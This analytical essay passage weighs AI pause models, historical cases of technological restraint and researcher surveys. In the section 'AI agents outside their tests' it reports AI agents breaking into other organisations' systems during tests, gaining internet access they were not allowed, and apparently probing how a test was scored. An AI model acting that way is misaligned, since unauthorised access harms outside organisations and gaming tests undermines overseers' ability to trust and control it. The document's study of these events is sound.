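Economists have also begun to model pauses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) considers an AI company that divides its computers among customers, research on more powerful systems and research on safety. Both operating its current system and building a stronger one create danger. Slowing down without extra safety work increases the total risk, because the company still takes the same dangerous steps and operates dangerous systems for longer between them.

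Gan assumes that the company can fall no more than 12 months behind its usual schedule, since a rival might otherwise overtake it. The company could first put all its computing power into safety research and catch up on development later. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts development a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest to make its systems safer.

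In Gan's main scenario, proceeding at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A plan of this kind can reduce that to 8%, even if safety research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Customers would receive no services for the first two years and would lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, seven and a half months of learning are enough to meet the safety limit, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

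These numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model also treats the rival only as a deadline, so the rival cannot react to what the company does. But Gan shows why the design of a pause matters. Buterin's brake would give people more time to think, though it might also take away the computers that safety researchers need.

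### If successors count as much as people

All these calculations change if machines can inherit the value of the future. In 2003 Bostrom defined existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* measures the future by the area under a curve that tracks humanity. In a reply to a reader of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord explained that he did not intend this method to measure all the value in the universe.

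In the example of the 1,000-year history, the speed-up carried a 1% chance of immediate extinction. Suppose the 1% is now the chance that humanity ends, whether or not successors follow, and that successors' lives count as much as human ones. The result then depends on what comes after people. Without the speed-up, the total is still 500,000.

| What follows humanity in the 1% case | Expected total |
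|---|---|
| Successors who carry on as well as people would have | 501,000 |
| Successors stuck for good at a value of 100 a year | 496,990 |
| Machines that feel nothing, if value requires consciousness | 495,990 |
| Nothing at all | 495,990 |
| Successors who suffer, at a value of −100 a year | 494,990 |

Only the first makes the speed-up worthwhile. Counting successors equally therefore does not remove the danger of an engineered plague that leaves nobody behind, a machine civilisation in which nobody is conscious, or a bad order that lasts forever. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) recalls Bostrom's phrase for such a machine civilisation, a "Disneyland with no children". Successors could also still destroy themselves later.

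If the 1% case always ended in either flourishing successors or nothing, the speed-up would be worthwhile as long as successors followed at least four times in five. Nobody knows the real proportion. The calculation also counts the violent death of everyone alive as no loss if equally happy successors replace them, which most people would not accept.

### Without a measure or a planner

These models assume that someone can say what makes one future better than another and that someone can change the pace of growth. U/acc writers reject both assumptions.

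Calculating a break-even risk requires some measure of value, and Garton and Land do not offer human benefit as one. They also cannot use Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result to support their position, because it supports speed as a way to keep humanity alive.

*Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model* assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which it calls "a big if!" Berger would say that society cannot, at least for long. Suppose he is right, and nobody ever gives up consumption to make technology safer. With the figures in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year along with technology, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 135 years. If technology grows by 4% a year, this falls to 84 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, so faster growth only makes it happen sooner.

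Berger could answer that individuals and small firms will protect themselves without a planner, and that some inventions, such as vaccines, make the world safer. That is possible, and speed would help again if self-protection and safer inventions reduced the danger fast enough. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who are sympathetic to speed, say that accelerating without a reason to expect safer technology relies on "blind hope".

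Gan's scenario requires a few companies to move their computers from one kind of research to another for seven and a half months, and a government to be able to check that they did. It does not require anyone to direct history. An equation cannot show whether a government could manage this, or what rival countries would do in the meantime.

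## Evidence on whether technology can be slowed or steered

Berger argued mainly from theory that collective efforts like the one in Gan's plan would fail in the long run. But people have tried to hold back particular technologies many times, and some of the results are documented.

### Seven months without the experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 many laboratories could splice genes. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments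 that used DNA from animal viruses.

The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions that became stricter with the risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments without a reported incident. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, so the pause does not seem to have held medicine back for long.

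What the pause prevented is harder to determine. In 1979 scientists found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The paused experiments may have been safe all along, in which case the seven months gave people time to check but saved no lives.

Berg's field was also easy to slow down because it was small, depended on government grants, and was not yet making anyone money. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing competitors to clone the rat insulin gene and used a piece of bacterial DNA before the government had certified it, as the rules required. The team later destroyed the material.

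### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production, and later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

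Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and rich members helped poor ones pay to convert their factories. Both measures gave countries less reason to let others bear the cost. It also helped that few companies made CFCs. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, resisted limits for years, but it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Scientists have also measured chlorine in the upper atmosphere and confirmed that it peaked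 and then fell.

At least one group of producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They did not need anyone's permission to do this because the wind had carried the gas across the sea. Emissions fell back by 2019.

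Governments did all this by measuring a few gases. They didn't have to track every variable in the economy, which Berger thought planners must do. He could fairly reply that they hardly touched the process he had in mind, since firms went on selling refrigerators and markets replaced one product with another, as they often do. Some of the new gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. But if governments can remove a dangerous product from every country without contradicting his forecast, then the forecast doesn't rule out doing the same with a dangerous kind of AI.

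### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention at once. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used gene splicing to make germs that antibiotics could not kill. Berg's letter had warned of something close to this, but the organisers of Asilomar had left biological warfare off the agenda.

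In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues visited after the Soviet Union fell, and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed.

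The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Soviet leaders also suspected the Americans of cheating. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The ban still had some effect. The United States destroyed its stocks, and most members seem never to have built such weapons, although many may not have wanted any. It did not stop a powerful government that expected to gain from cheating and had little fear of getting caught.

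### What three cases can settle

A writer who chose alcohol prohibition and music piracy instead could make steering look hopeless. Failures may also be easier to notice than successes, because a technology that people abandoned early leaves little to study.

Even a random sample of this size would leave the true success rate very uncertain. If two out of three attempts succeed, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 per cent.

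The long run is harder still, because a good record over four decades is compatible with near-certain failure over five centuries. The Montreal Protocol has lasted 39 years. If such an agreement had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing every year, it would have a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long, but only about one chance in 24,000 of lasting 500 years. Not every restraint has to last for centuries, though. Once companies have closed their CFC factories and substitutes are cheap, few people have any reason to go back to CFCs.

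The cases refute the stronger claim that no collective can ever hold a technology back. Berger claimed only that such efforts fail in the long run, but he gave no date, so he can explain away any success by saying that it has not failed yet.

### Companies that stopped for a while

AI lacks much of what helped the 1987 Montreal Protocol restrict CFCs. Nobody has a cheap substitute for AI, and the companies that make it expect enormous profits. As with CFCs, though, only a few companies make the most advanced systems, and in 2026 two of them repeatedly halted some of their own work.

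In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Land and Berger would have expected this, since a company that stops alone may only lose business to a less careful competitor.

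Six months later, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

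| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, by its account of 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September to 1 October |
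| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |

All three of OpenAI's pauses in training have therefore ended. The last followed an incident on 20 September, so it lasted eleven days at most. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI tightened its security and blocked internet access before it resumed. It announced this only on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. It is unclear whether Anthropic has brought back every environment it paused.

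These pauses show that a company can stop training when its managers decide to. They are weak evidence about collective steering, because each company acted alone and soon resumed training. Berg's letter, by contrast, appears to have stopped researchers in many laboratories from doing two kinds of experiment for seven months.

The pauses were also short compared with the speedup in development. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. At double speed, a company that stopped for two weeks would still do in a year what used to take 100 weeks.

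METR's estimate is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say by how much.

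### Rules for everyone

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described a struggle within the industry to turn warnings into action. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, to coordinate their pace, and to support international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

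On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Three days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

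So the government asked companies to monitor themselves more closely but did not ask them to slow down. Closer monitoring might make AI safer, since a company can fix a fault without delaying anything else. But a company that honours the accord has no assurance that its rivals will too, which is the problem Anthropic cited in February.

Earlier in the year, forecasters had disagreed about when governments would restrict AI models before release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expected early restrictions pointed out that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model because of what it could do, and that the European Union would gain new powers in August. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The accord fits the second view better, though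 it is only one agreement in one country.

Checking compliance is also much harder with AI than it was with CFCs, because without mandatory audits an AI company can hide what it is doing more easily than a factory can hide a leaking gas. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but METR gets this access only because the company allows it, whereas a bank cannot turn away its examiners. Some American states are beginning to require independent audits of AI companies, and Congress is debating them, but such rules have not yet taken effect.

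### AI agents outside their tests

The incidents behind these pauses involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had got into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

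These incidents show that AI systems sometimes act outside the limits their developers intend. They also resemble a mild form of what Omohundro predicted. METR investigated the Hugging Face case and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into another company, but they did it as a step towards something else.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. People discovered the activity and stopped it. An agent can break into a badly protected computer without being able to take over a country, and many software faults cause damage without growing into anything worse.

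A rough calculation shows how much an incident like this might reasonably change someone's mind. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will eventually lose control of AI. She believes such incidents are certain to happen first if people will lose control, and 60 per cent likely to happen even if they won't. After the incidents, her estimate should rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16 per cent. It should rise much further if she had thought such incidents very unlikely in a safe world.

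In a 2026 review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. If people keep finding and fixing such faults before systems become much more capable, the incidents could make AI safer.

### What researchers expect

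In November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such near-term forecasts outliers, even among people who fear AI most. Surveys better reflect what researchers in general think.

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked whether the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A different group asked researchers a similar question for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment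 of the human species". It collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Year of survey | Researchers in the sample | Outcome they judged | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 2% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
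| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but earlier figures are not strictly comparable because the question changed. The later wording also covers a future in which people survive but have no control over their lives, and it sets no deadline. The mean in 2024 was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because some researchers gave very high answers.

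AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest round of its survey, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of those who answered the questions on extinction put the chance at 10 per cent or more. If only a fifth of the people who did not reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 per cent. The people who did not reply could also be more worried than those who did. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts argues that critics have misunderstood its methods and underestimate how robust they are.

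Some critics object to the survey question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing promotes fear of extinction, and quotes the view that such speculation distracts people from discrimination and threats to privacy. One way to test this is to let people name their own concerns. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the University College London survey of 4,260 covered in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys' results can both be right, since researchers may take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else.

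### Opinions, not frequencies

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from advanced AI the way an insurer estimates the risk of house fires, because there are no records of many civilisations that built advanced AI and how many of them died out. People also can't check a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent the way they can check a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days when she gave a 10 per cent chance.

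Such judgements depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

Agreement would not turn these opinions into measurements either, since a number can look well established simply because it appears in many places. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The middle nine-tenths of answers from human researchers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys,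 experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written.

Studies of smaller catastrophes also depend on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But they counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005. They also expected affordable precautions to lower all 24 risks, which suggests they thought some steering was possible. Even with precautions, they put five risks above 10 per cent, including the centralisation of power.

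Expert opinion still has some value, because researchers know more about AI than most people do. Verdon's claim that the chance of catastrophe is "zero or near zero" is also an opinion, and about half of the researchers who answered in 2024 put that chance at 10 per cent or more. But putting the median estimate into one of the economists' formulas does not give a measured limit on how fast to go.

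### Do researchers want to slow down?

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace than the current one was chosen by 34 per cent, a slower pace by 34 per cent, and the current pace by 29 per cent. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent in 2024. In 2023, about three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*.

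Newer polls suggest more support for slowing down, but they are less reliable. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. The two figures need not conflict, since the second includes people who want a complete stop. But even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and AI Impacts had asked a different question, so comparing the two polls cannot establish a trend.

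The researchers in these surveys also have less control over AI than Berg's colleagues had over gene splicing. The biologists who agreed to stop in 1974 were the people doing the experiments. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at academic conferences, where the leading AI companies publish less and less, so its survey probably under-represents the people who could stop a training run.
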